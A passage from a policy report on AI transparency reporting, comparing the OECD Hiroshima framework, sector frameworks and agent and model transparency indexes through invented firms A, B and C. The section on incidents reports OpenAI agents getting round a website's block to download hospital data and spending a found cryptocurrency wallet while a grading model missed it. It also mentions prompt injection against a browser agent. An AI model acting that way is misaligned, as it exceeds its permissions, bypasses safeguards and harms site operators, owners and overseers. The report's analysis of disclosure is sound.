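| EU marking code | Section 1 | Probably Section 1, since its product writes text | Section 2, if it publishes deep fakes or unreviewed text of public interest | Out: it generates proteins, not media or prose |

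B gains most from a framework for its sector, because the CHAI card has a place for the error rates B's customers want to see. D has the most suitable set of promises but the least suitable way to report on them. For C, none of the narrower frameworks leads to a public account of how a hospital uses AI safely, and the survey closest to its role is not specific to medicine.

### A shorter Hiroshima form

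Bogen and colleagues think it may be useful to develop a separate "HAIP-lite" framework for organisations that would struggle with some questions in the main Hiroshima form because they lack capacity or capabilities. They want to reach these organisations without lowering expectations in the main form.

The researchers found that, in the first reports, large model developers had the resources to answer in detail but often stayed vague or referred readers to their own documents. They want these companies to explain, for example, whether their safety teams are independent of the teams that build products, and who can decide in a high-risk situation. They also recognise that too many such questions could discourage smaller companies. A shorter form for everyone would help smaller companies but also let large developers explain less. With two forms, the OECD could ask large developers for more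 detail and smaller companies for less.

They do not list the questions for a shorter form. In the first reports, smaller developers often described risk assessment and testing in detail but wrote little about governance, which suggests that a shorter form could save work by asking less about governance. B's version might cover what its assistant does, whose model it uses, how it tests the notes, how hospitals can report an error, and who at B is responsible. It could leave out research funding.

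HAIP-lite would divide firms by capacity, whereas CHAI and PAI divide them by subject. It would make reporting less work for B, but the questions would be no more specific to medicine. D would benefit less, because the main form's lack of relevance is as much a problem for D as its length.

### Weaker standards, duplicate reports and gaps

A shorter form could become an easier standard for firms whose mistakes are just as harmful. In the EU marking code, Bontcheva and colleagues handle this problem well by letting small firms keep simpler compliance documents and scale staff training to their size, without relaxing the requirements on how reliably software must detect the marks. A HAIP-lite form could likewise require less detail from B about committees but just as much about testing.

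C would also have trouble comparing B's short report with a larger competitor's long one. The comparison would be easier if every question in HAIP-lite also appeared, in the same words, in the main form. Bogen and colleagues suggest a stable core with separate modules that the OECD could update, though their aim is to keep the framework current, not specifically to help small firms. Modules for health care or biological design could be added to the same core, which would give B and D relevant questions without a separate framework for each.

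Duplicate reporting is a more immediate worry for a firm of 40. If B sells in Europe and the United States, it might have to maintain a Hiroshima report, a CHAI card and the documentation for the EU marking code. From January 2025, an American rule known as HTI-1 also required AI products distributed by electronic health record vendors to disclose 31 facts, according to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. CHAI designed its card to help developers of predictive tools meet that rule, and signatories of the EU code may reuse existing documents. B could also link to its card from its Hiroshima report. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO advise companies to map all such requirements onto one internal system.

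About three-quarters of the large companies in the sample that cite a governance framework cite only one. Duplicate reporting may therefore not yet be a common burden, although a company can adhere to one framework and still report under several.

The gaps between sectors are harder to close. If a firm sells one transcription tool to hospitals, courts and call centres, CHAI's card would cover the hospital version, but a court that relied on a wrong transcript might have no equivalent to consult. Narrow frameworks also depend on somebody to organise them, as CHAI did for health care and protein designers did for their field. Only 2.9% of the energy companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO sample publicly adhere to any AI framework, compared with 34.4% in communication services. If the OECD left specialised tools to sector bodies, a firm that supplies AI to power stations might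 have nowhere to report. A general form would give it a place to describe its risks, even if the form fitted poorly.

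## Whether firms that do not train models can answer the questions

The first Hiroshima reports help show how badly a general form fits specialised firms. Under version 1 of the framework, the OECD asked the same 39 questions of frontier developers, telecoms companies, a school and a consultancy with fewer than ten people, and published their answers.

### The evidence from the first reports

Bogen and colleagues conducted the widest study of those answers, a joint project of Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. They present their findings from the 24 reports, a survey and interviews together, so readers often can't tell which of these sources supports a particular claim.

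The reports are the most reliable evidence, because anyone can look up the answers. They show which questions firms answered, avoided or misread, but rarely why. They also come only from organisations that finished the form, so they exclude firms that gave up halfway.

The researchers used the survey partly to reach people outside that group. The 110 responses came from a convenience sample, made up of whoever saw the request and replied. The questionnaire that Bogen and colleagues append shows that only people who knew the framework but had not reported were asked which sections were hard to complete. They do not give the size of this group. About half of all respondents had heard of the framework without knowing it in detail, so there may have been few informed answers on particular questions. Respondents could call themselves developers or deployers, but had no separate option for a firm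 like B, which builds a product on another company's model. The survey is useful for identifying possible reasons for poor fit, but it does not reliably show how common each one is.

Interviewees included people who had helped design the framework, civil society representatives, and practitioners from major developers and deployers. They could explain choices that a written report does not. But the researchers mention no interviews with small firms, so their account of those firms' difficulties probably rests mainly on the reports and the survey. Brookings also receives unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which had reported. There is no obvious sign that the donations softened the study, which criticises large developers for vague answers.

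In September 2025, the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, its analysis of the first 20 reports. Bogen and colleagues describe it as a synthesis of practices across the form's seven sections. The analysis is more useful for learning what the reporting organisations do than for learning which questions other firms could not answer, because it drew only on organisations that had completed the form.

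Companies told the OECD that they had been unsure whether to describe the whole organisation or particular systems, and whether to write as a developer or a deployer. Large companies in the Tokyo interviews had the same doubts. Thirteen reports were company-wide and ten were mixed, while eight were written mainly as a developer and six mainly as a deployer. The six deployer reports show that an organisation can complete the form from that perspective, but not how well it can do so.

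### Why some questions did not fit

The most obvious obstacle is that firms further down the supply chain cannot see how their suppliers trained a model. They can still describe how they vet those suppliers, which tells customers more than answering "not applicable". For example, KYP.ai, a German company whose software analyses how employees use their computers, relies partly on outside AI engines. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states that the company assesses AI vendors with the Delphi method, in which experts make separate judgements and then revise them after seeing one another's.

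At some firms, customers choose the data that goes into the product. When asked about data quality, KYP.ai replied that its customers determine what they process and how long they keep it. B could say much the same, since hospitals decide which consultations to record. The answer is correct, but it leaves the question to the customer, who may never file a report. KYP.ai partly made up for this by adding that it advises customers on data quality before they introduce AI and tests an exact copy of the product on its own staff.

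Advisers and service firms have a different difficulty. Bogen and colleagues found that the information these firms need is often spread among clients, partners and departments that have little to do with each other. This can happen inside a large company too. TELUS Digital's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mentions a data annotation business, which would label training data for other firms. On data quality, however, the company answered that it had no specific policies and explained that employees can update their personal information, which is about staff records. The annotation business presumably checks its labels, but whoever drafted the answer did not describe how. Elsewhere the company wrote that its own oversight "may include an AI Ethics Committee or similar body", perhaps because the drafter could not find out whether it did.

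Small firms may have nobody to write or describe governance policies. Bogen and colleagues tentatively attribute smaller developers' thin answers on governance to limited resources and less mature processes. In *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*, the OECD estimated that version 1 would take three to four hours, or about five or six minutes a question, depending on how easily a firm could gather the information. That is enough time to paste in an existing policy, but not to decide for the first time who may stop a release. A shortage of staff probably affects small firms more by leaving them with less to report than by leaving them less time to fill in the form.

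Some specialised firms thought the framework was mainly for foundation model developers. The OECD's wording made this easy to believe. Its instructions for version 1 invited "organisations developing advanced AI systems" to take part. When the OECD (2025) announced its analysis, it reported on "leading AI developers", although its own summary lists advisory, research and educational bodies among the 20 organisations. The OECD now welcomes deployers as well on its reporting page, but the menu beside one of its posts from December 2026 still has the older invitation.

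Choosing questions to fit each firm's role would help firms that cannot see their supplier's data or do not control their customers' data. It would help much less if a firm has no governance policy or its departments do not talk to each other.

### Three firms' answers to the same questions

Three of the 2025 reports illustrate the obstacles. They come from TELUS Digital, a large company; KYP.ai, which has 50 to 249 employees; and Data Privacy and AI (2025), a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees. The consultancy's answers switch between "we" and "I", which suggests that one person wrote them.

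| Question | TELUS Digital | Data Privacy and AI | KYP.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do you classify AI risks? | Registers its AI tools and assesses them by the EU AI Act's categories | Works through the Act's categories, then looks at users, purpose and what happens if the system fails | Follows a US government framework and reviews risks twice a year |
| When do you test in secure environments? | Before release, in a test environment kept apart from live systems | "not applicable", then general advice on when testing should happen | During design, before release and before handing over a new server |
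| Do you disclose the sources of training data? | "not applicable" | "yes", and it advises clients to do so | Customers control the data |
| How do people know they are dealing with AI? | "not applicable" | Is not a developer, but advises clients to label their systems | A pop-up asks for consent, and users can see the data held on them |

All three could answer the first question, and none needed to have trained a model to do so. Their approach resembles that of Rakuten, a Japanese internet group that does train language models. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) begins by basing its risk categories on Japanese and international standards, including the US framework that KYP.ai follows. Both kinds of firm can answer the question because any organisation that uses AI has to decide which uses worry it.

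The answers on training data are the least informative. One firm wrote "not applicable", the consultancy wrote "yes" and a third firm pointed to its customers, so readers still do not know where any training data came from. The consultancy also told the OECD several times that it was not a developer, so it is unclear what data it could be disclosing.

KYP.ai marked no question as not applicable. Its experience with the form in the 2024 pilot may have helped. It also used an answer about sharing risks to name a danger particular to its product, that employers might use the software to micromanage individuals. The OECD form has no question about workplace surveillance, so a reader who wanted to know how KYP.ai prevents it would have to piece the answer together from remarks on consent, anonymisation and customer settings.

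### Mismatches and avoidable gaps

The three reports contain 117 answers, of which eight are marked "not applicable". These eight do not all have the same cause. A firm may not do the activity in question, which is a true mismatch between the question and the firm, or it may have something relevant to report and leave it out, which is an avoidable gap.

| Firm | Question marked "not applicable" | Mismatch or gap |
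|---|---|---|
| Data Privacy and AI | Testing in secure environments | True mismatch: it develops no AI |
| Data Privacy and AI | Research on authenticating content | Avoidable: "none" would have been an answer |
| TELUS Digital | Sources of training data, including annotation | Probably a mismatch on sources; avoidable on annotation |
| TELUS Digital | Privacy policies covering AI | Avoidable: it has a public customer privacy policy and could have explained whether it covers AI |
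| TELUS Digital | Other ways of being transparent about AI | Avoidable: it labels its AI product |
| TELUS Digital | Sharing information on AI incidents | Avoidable: it tells clients about security incidents |
| TELUS Digital | Telling people they are dealing with AI | Avoidable: it labels its AI product |
| TELUS Digital | Marking AI-made content | Unclear: it depends on what the product generates |

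On this reading, five of the eight were avoidable and only one was plainly a mismatch. Sorting them is a matter of judgement, and three reports are too few to estimate a rate for all firms. Two of the three are also the ones that Bogen and colleagues single out as examples of poor fit.

TELUS Digital gave six "not applicable" answers, and for three of them it explained that it "does not deploy Advanced AI systems". In one of those three, it added that its product Fuel iX is clearly labelled as an AI system. The version 1 form did not define "advanced", and whether the company should have answered depends on what the word means. If it means the most capable models in the world, the company may have been right to mark all three "not applicable". Bogen and colleagues take a broader meaning from the OECD that includes almost any machine-learning product. Under that meaning, Fuel iX counts and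 the company should have answered.

Role-based questions would have solved some of this. In version 2.0, the OECD recommends the question on training data only to model developers, so TELUS Digital could skip it without a long explanation. The icon for application developers would also have shown the company that the OECD did want to know how people recognise Fuel iX as AI. But selecting a role will not change the mind of a company that thinks its AI is not advanced enough to report on. The shorter list also would not have prompted TELUS Digital to describe its annotation work, because the OECD asks about annotation only in the question meant for firms that buy annotation.

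Sometimes it is better to adapt a question to the firm's role than to drop it. The Canadian government did this with the Code itself in a toolkit for small firms that use AI, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations preparing a Hiroshima report. The toolkit identifies three of the Code's 11 actions as particularly hard for such firms: assessing risks before release, dealing with problems after deployment, and developing and adopting technical standards. On standards, the Canadian government encourages small firms to look for chances to join industry-led standard-setting, and notes that they can reduce their risk by choosing suppliers whose products meet AI standards. C could quite easily answer a question about how it chooses suppliers. On risks before release, the toolkit advises firms to think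 through what could go wrong in every task before using AI for it. A hospital can do this without knowing how A trained the model.

### Answers that fill the box

The eight "not applicable" answers are easy to spot. A more common problem in these three reports is an answer that looks complete but addresses something other than the question.

Data Privacy and AI, a consultancy, used the phrase "I recommend to my clients" in eight of its answers. When the OECD asked how it protects valuable assets such as model weights, it recommended an information security standard. The advice is sensible but does not show how the consultancy protects its own files. Other answers are short but more useful. When asked whether it labels AI-made content, it wrote "no, not yet. How can we find the standards?" The OECD can solve this problem for small firms by linking to the standards, but changing its questions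 would not help.

TELUS Digital, by contrast, gave a long list of security practices, such as quarterly vulnerability assessments and access controls, when asked whether it publishes documents on what its AI systems can and cannot do. Its report is 43 pages long, the second longest of the 24, and much of it describes general information security. The company acknowledged this in one answer, writing that its practices included "some that may apply to AI systems".

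Asked the same question about which documents were public, KYP.ai listed a risk assessment, a policy on responsible use, penetration test results and a description of its platform, but noted that they were available on request. KYP.ai clearly had the information, so neither its role nor its size explains why it named no public documents. Like many firms that sell to other businesses, it was used to giving such documents to customers under contract.

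### Large developers that could have answered

Some of the companies that train models also gave very general replies, which suggests that ignorance of the training data was not the main cause of poor answers. Bogen and colleagues describe two patterns among foundation model developers. Some wrote at length about their institutions and procedures, relying on documents they had published themselves, but were vague about how their policies work day to day. Others gave short, uniform answers and directed readers to a link.

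The researchers do not count how many developers followed each pattern, and reports from large companies varied. They say enterprise technology companies wrote detailed, technical reports that described safety teams, automated testing and the evaluation of frontier models. Telecoms operators and IT services firms were also methodical, but mostly fitted AI into their existing risk management and wrote little about risks specific to AI. A report's length does not show how candid it is. Bogen and colleagues' table lists Microsoft's report at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30, Anthropic's at ten and the consultancy's at nine.

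About a third of the 24 reports linked extensively to outside material. This is reasonable, because a company that has already published a 100-page account of its safety tests gains nothing by retyping it, and readers who want detail can follow the link. Amanda Craig, who leads public policy on responsible AI at Microsoft, told the OECD that the framework could play a valuable role by "streamlining the reporting process". A company that values the framework for this reason will prefer to reuse what it has already published.

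Some links replaced the answer instead of adding to it. Suppose C wants to know how A tests its model for errors in medical dictation. A's report links to a general page on safety, which A has rewritten twice since filing. C cannot tell which version A meant, or whether the testing has since become stricter or laxer. Smaller organisations had fewer documents to link to and tended to answer in the form itself. Bogen and colleagues call it a paradox that companies under heavy public scrutiny and with the means to say more may give less detail.

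They suggest that competition and exposure to regulation shaped these choices, which is plausible but hard to prove from the reports. The wording of the form also affected the answers. Many questions were of the type "Does your organisation do X?", which a company can answer truthfully in a sentence. For example, companies tended to report that they had privacy policies without explaining how they hide personal details in training data or stop a model from repeating what users have typed into it. A company with nothing to hide might still have written only what the OECD asked for.

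Firms therefore gave poor answers in the first round for two broad reasons. Some lacked the information, and others had it but shared little of it. Sorting questions by role only partly addresses the first problem. It hardly affects the second, because the OECD already recommends 30 of the 31 version 2.0 questions to model developers, and A could answer all of them with a link. Bogen and colleagues propose remedies for vague answers that have little to do with roles. Firms would be asked to answer in the form even if this means copying text from elsewhere, to explain briefly what each link contains, and to follow short examples of good answers on each topic. The form would also include more sub-questions, such as how a company prioritises risks, where firms might otherwise reply in general terms.

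Each of those extra sub-questions adds work for B as well as A. The two remedies can work together, because once the OECD has excused a firm from questions the firm cannot answer, the OECD can reasonably expect more detail on the rest.

### What readers cannot compare

One of the framework's stated purposes was to let readers compare how organisations handle risk, but the organisations' different choices of scope and perspective made this difficult. The 24 reports can be paired in 276 ways. Both organisations chose the same scope, company-wide or mixed, in only 123 of those pairs. Both wrote mainly as developers, or both mainly as deployers, in only 43 of the 276, or about one in six. Few readers would pick two reports at random, but even two close competitors may have made different choices.

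Firms are also hard to compare when they do not separate what they do from what they plan. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not make this distinction when describing their governance. KYP.ai was clearer than most, reporting that it held one level of a security attestation, was aiming for the next by August 2025, and had AI literacy training still to come that year. Readers can later check whether it kept to this plan. TELUS Digital wrote that its oversight "may include" an ethics committee, which readers cannot check in the same way.

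The reports also contained few numbers. The researchers point out that the G7 and the OECD designed the framework to document approaches, not to measure how well they work, so few figures were to be expected. This is still a serious limitation for C. Two suppliers may both report testing their assistants before each release, even though one catches nearly every wrong dose and the other misses a third of them.

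Making reports easier to find would be simpler than improving the answers in them. The OECD reporting page lets visitors browse by keyword, country and reporting period, so a hospital looking for application developers would have to know their names or guess at a keyword. Bogen and colleagues suggest letting readers filter reports by type of organisation, size and topic.

### Reports under version 2.0

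By 19 November 2026, the OECD had listed 35 reports from the period since the relaunch. At least 15 of the organisations had also reported under version 1, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Data Privacy and AI. Comparing each organisation's two reports is the clearest test of whether the new form fits better. This comparison is not yet possible for two of the three firms discussed above. KYP.ai had pledged to use the new form, according to the OECD launch note, but was not on the list. TELUS Digital was not on it either, although its parent company TELUS was.

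The results on AI agents are early evidence that answers have become easier to count. The OECD could work out how many organisations build or deploy agents, and how many of those look beyond the model when they assess the risks. Such counts were hard to draw from free text, in which each firm chose its own scope. The results do not show whether deployers found the other questions easier to answer, because the OECD asked organisations in every role the main question on agents.

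Firms could give fewer "not applicable" answers without disclosing more about themselves, because ticking a box takes less knowledge than writing a paragraph. Better signs of disclosure would be a consultancy describing its own use of AI instead of its advice to clients, an annotation firm explaining how it checks labels, and a large developer writing out answers it previously gave only as links.

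## Whether developers' reports reveal what happens in applications

Suppose A wrote out every answer in its Hiroshima report instead of linking to its website. Readers would learn how A trained and tested its model, but people disagree about how much readers would learn about B's note-taking assistant. If most of the danger comes from the model, A's report covers most of what the public needs to know, and reports from B and C would add little. If harm depends on how B builds the model into a product and how C uses that product, A's report leaves out much of what matters, and the gap remains as long as B and C publish nothing.

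One argument for covering only developers is that a few models underlie a great many products, so a handful of good reports would inform the public about thousands of products at once. The same fact can also support covering more firms, because companies use the same model to draft medical notes, handle sales enquiries and operate web browsers, and its developer designed few of these products.

### What the makers of AI agents publish

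The most systematic evidence on products built around models concerns AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. Each had to pursue loosely worded goals, choose its own tools and change things outside the conversation, such as files or web pages. It also had to be usable by the public without programming and show some sign of importance, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion. Twelve are chat products, five are browser agents, and 13 are platforms on which businesses set up agents for work such as sales and customer support.

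The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, as of the end of 2025. Eight of the fields concern safety, including which risks the developer tested for and whether outsiders tested the agent. The researchers did no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (about one in six), including 135 of the 240 safety fields (more than half).

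| What the researchers found in public documents | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No default practice of telling people they are dealing with AI | 21 |
| No safeguards against harmful actions | 9 |
| Scores on tests of capability | 9 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |

The four system cards describe ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that trained the underlying model themselves. No firm that built an agent on another company's model had published one. But Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that also trains its own models, had public information in only one of the eight safety fields, tying with Manus for last place.

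Someone who wants to cover only developers could object that the researchers counted what companies had published about the agent and ignored what was known about the model inside it. A customer whose agent runs on Claude can read Anthropic's system card for Claude, but the researchers didn't count that card towards the agent's disclosures. The 135 blanks therefore overstate how little a customer can find out, at least about risks that come from the model.

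Staufer and colleagues reply that an agent's safety also depends on its tools, its memory and the rules its maker sets. They warn that buyers and regulators who rely on documents about the model alone may feel safer than they should. One example is Perplexity's Comet, a browser that carries out tasks on the web. In 2025, security researchers showed that text on a malicious web page could work as a command to Comet, an attack known as prompt injection. A model's developer can train it to resist such text, but Perplexity decided which accounts Comet could reach and how much it could do without asking. Perplexity has published research on defending against these attacks, but the index contains no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

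### How many agents depend on another firm's model

Staufer and colleagues report that almost all the agents use GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The main exceptions are the Chinese agents, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The researchers do not give an exact count of agents that depend on another firm's model, but it must be well below "almost all", because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make several of the 30 agents themselves.

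The researchers see a danger in this concentration, since an outage or a drop in safety in one model could affect many products at once. But they also point out that it could make evaluation easier, because testers can focus on a few models. This is probably the study's best argument for covering only developers, and it works well for dangers that vary little between products. If A's model can explain how to make a toxin, A's tests are relevant to every product built on it. Whether B's draft notes contain a wrong dose depends much more on what B has built.

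HubSpot's Breeze has a supply chain much like the one that links A, B and C. Businesses set up Breeze agents by filling in templates, and the agents run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues describe each agent as a joint product of HubSpot and its customer, "but neither fully controls or has visibility into the other's contribution". HubSpot cannot foresee everything its customers will do with the agents, and they have no way to inspect the model. HubSpot hired a security firm to try to break in, but did not publish the method or the results.

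B would not qualify for the index, which excludes agents made for one field such as medicine. The index also lacks most small companies. They may publish less than HubSpot because they have fewer staff, or more because hospitals insist on it. A company with a blank field may also have run tests without publishing them, and some firms have since used their version 2.0 Hiroshima reports to describe how they look for the risks of agents.

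### What model developers publish about use and impact

A's report could make up for the lack of reports from B and C only if it covered what happens after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that this is one of the subjects on which developers publish least.

The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 on 100 indicators, ranging from the sources of training data to the model's effects on the economy. Seven of the 13 submitted reports about their own practices. The researchers gathered the information themselves for the other six: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Companies could then respond to their scores.

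The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the impact of that use. A knows its own training data and compute, so it can publish them. It knows only part of what happens when its models are used, because much of that use takes place at companies such as B and C.

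The average had been 58 a year earlier. The researchers changed many of the indicators and some of the companies between the two editions, so the fall may partly reflect a harder test. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies that had signed the EU's code for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they published more on subjects such as their usage policies, which are rules for customers. If A forbids customers to use its model for medical decisions without a doctor's review, readers learn what A expects of B, but not whether C's doctors read the drafts.

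Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) deals more directly with the period after release. The report, by Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, examines more than 150 papers, websites and other documents on 13 providers, which Smith (2026) lists in *Report on foundation model impacts released*. Nine of the providers also appear in the transparency index, and the other four are the Allen Institute for AI, Cohere, Microsoft and Stability AI.

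Pratt and Tanjaya looked at four practices: sharing information on usage, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing users' feedback. The leading companies made significant progress on usage and moderate progress on the other three. The other companies made limited progress on reporting incidents and violations, and Partnership on AI rates their progress on usage as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. The ratings measure change over a year, so a company that began with almost nothing could make significant progress and still publish little.

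Pratt and Tanjaya write that the public has more information than ever on how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. They also found that companies which host their own models can study use without compromising privacy, so A could work out what share of its traffic involves medical notes and publish the figure. A could not tell from that traffic which notes contained a wrong dose, because it would need to ask the doctor or check the patient's file. If B ran an open-weight model on its own servers, the model's developer would not even see the requests.

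Partnership on AI reports that when developers ask users for feedback, they give priority to security over safety more broadly, and that companies often overlook harm to users when they report incidents. A hospital that found a way to steal data through A's model might therefore get a faster response than one that found a pattern of wrong doses.

Partnership on AI's earlier report, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, lists information on downstream applications among the things developers could share. If A published a list of the kinds of product its customers build, a patient could at least learn that medical note-taking was one of them. But A would have to rely on what B chose to tell it about how well those products work.

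Neither study can distinguish information that developers lack from information they withhold. A developer that is withholding information can be asked for more, but if it never had the information, the question has to go to other firms involved in the application. Individual incidents are more useful for telling the two cases apart, because one can ask who was in a position to notice what happened.

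### Incidents at OpenAI and at Binance

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents doing things nobody had authorised, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company set up a page for these cases after its agents were involved in the Hugging Face hack in July, and has since adopted a framework for such disclosures.

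In one case from June, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The site blocked its first request, but the model got around the block. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its written reasoning. A second model, which OpenAI was using to grade the work, did not consistently flag the behaviour. In another case, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, after reasoning that the owner had effectively abandoned the money.

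These cases arose in OpenAI's own testing and research. OpenAI set the task, ran the model and kept the record of its reasoning, so it could explain them better than any other company could. The operator of the government website might have noticed odd traffic, but could not have known why a model was looking for hospital beds. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of such activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). These cases are strong evidence that reports from model developers can reveal things that nobody else would.

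The 19 cases OpenAI disclosed are weak evidence that developers know promptly what their models do. Most date from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, even though it had full access to its own records. A model developer would have much less information if the same thing happened inside another company's product.

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, which was using AI in its own work. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that American investigators blame a North Korean group. North Korea denies it.

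The attack took several months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters story based on the company's initial findings:

- In June, an employee who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
- In September, a second engineer downloaded malicious code after a fake job interview.
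- On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems.
- On 29 October, they used one of those systems, with stolen credentials, to start moving the money.

If Binance's tool ran on another company's model, that model's developer might have seen some unusual requests, but it would not have known whose computer they came from or what the tool could reach inside Binance. Only Binance could connect the tool with the theft. Even Binance first blamed a single laptop and found further breaches only later, partly because the hackers had destroyed traces.

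However, the theft does not prove that deployers should report on AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues that the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI tool. The other steps were familiar, such as a fake recruiter, reused passwords and an overly broad permission. A voluntary report on AI might have included a sentence about the internal tool and nothing about the rest. Binance also published its findings without any reporting framework, because it had lost $6.3 billion and had to explain the loss.

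A framework for model developers alone would cover OpenAI's cases but not Binance's, and the same is true of the new state laws on frontier developers. But two incidents are too few to show which kind is more common. OpenAI's cases come from one company's search of its own records, while the theft made the news because of its size. A note-taking assistant that gets a few doses wrong each week would probably not appear in either kind of account.

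### A military strike and three organisations

A strike that hit a school in Minab during the 2026 war on Iran, killing about 120 children, is a more painful example of how little a developer may know about the use of its model. The American military was using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Press reports citing American officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released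 its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

Anthropic, Palantir and the military are related in roughly the same way as A, B and C. If Anthropic's own leadership did not know whether Claude had contributed to the strike, the company's report could not establish it, however carefully it described Anthropic's tests of Claude. Palantir would know more about how Maven uses the model, but it has an obvious interest in the answer. Only the military knows what the people who approved the strike saw on their screens and what they checked.

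Military secrecy makes this an extreme case. A developer that serves ordinary businesses through an API can usually see more, and other people at Anthropic may know things that Amodei did not. The example also gives little support for inviting deployers to report voluntarily, because an army is unlikely to describe a strike on a school in an OECD questionnaire. The public needs an official investigation to learn about such a strike.

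### One error rate at three firms

An ordinary fact about B's assistant is a better test of who could report what, because hospitals are less secretive than armies. Suppose a patient wants to know how often the assistant gets a dose wrong when the speaker has a strong accent. The figures below are invented.

A can test its model on a collection of accented recordings and might find that it gets eight words in 100 wrong, against five in 100 for other speakers. This helps B choose a model, but it is a poor guide to how accurately the model transcribes doses, because a missed "the" counts as much as a "fifteen" transcribed as "fifty". B may also filter the sound or give the model a list of drug names, and A does not know how that affects the results.

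B can test the finished assistant. In 2,000 consultations, 400 have a speaker with a strong accent, and 12 of the drafts from those 400 (3%) contain a wrong dose, compared with 16 of the other 1,600 (1%). B has to pay somebody to listen to the recordings and note the accents, since medical files rarely mention them. With only 12 errors, the true rate for strong accents could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 5%.

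C can find out what reaches patients' files. It records 10,000 consultations a month, and 40% have a speaker with a strong accent, twice the share in B's test. At B's error rates, C should expect 180 wrong drafts a month, 120 from those 4,000 consultations and 60 from the other 6,000. If doctors catch 90% of the errors, 18 wrong doses a month enter the files. If they are rushed and catch only 60%, 72 wrong doses enter the files, four times as many, even though neither A nor B has changed anything.

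| Firm | What it could publish | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A (general-purpose model) | 8% of words wrong in accented speech | Doses, and everything B has added |
| B (note-taking assistant) | 3% of drafts with a wrong dose when a speaker has a strong accent | C's mix of speakers, and what its doctors catch |
| C (hospital group) | 18 or 72 wrong doses a month in patients' files | Why the errors happen, and whether other hospitals do better |

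C can measure this only by comparing a sample of signed notes with the recordings, which is impossible if it deletes each recording once the doctor has signed. Of the three, only B could collect such results from many hospitals and tell C whether its doctors miss more errors than most.

If a framework covered only A, the public would get the figure for words, which is accurate but almost useless to a patient. B's figure would be most useful to a hospital choosing a product, and C's would be most useful to the patient.

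### Deployers as readers, and what suppliers tell them privately

One could accept all this and still think that C should read reports rather than write them. C needs information from its suppliers to use their products safely, and Brown adds that many organisations need it to meet their own legal duties. When buyers cannot see how a developer trained or designed a model, they tend to judge it by its documents and performance, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. They then have to rely more on testing during installation and monitoring afterwards. A clear report from B would save C much of this work, but 40 hospital reports that repeated B's description of its assistant would add nothing useful.

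Under a contract, B can also privately give C information that it would never publish, such as its error rates, the names of its suppliers and a list of known weaknesses. Suppliers to businesses seem to be used to answering questions about such things. The three highest scorers in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other companies, and Wan and colleagues found such firms considerably more open than those that sell to consumers. But this also weakens the case for keeping the information private, because a firm that has already written the documents for its customers can publish a version of them with little extra work.

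Firms can also disclose information privately to regulators. In Brown's example of a tool that looks for lung cancer in X-rays, the medicines regulator has assessed the tool, and other public bodies can ask for the documents on its models. If a regulator checks such a tool well, patients may not need to read anything themselves. Partnership on AI observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, and argues that this cannot create trust without public reporting alongside it. This view is unsurprising because the organisation exists partly to promote public reporting.

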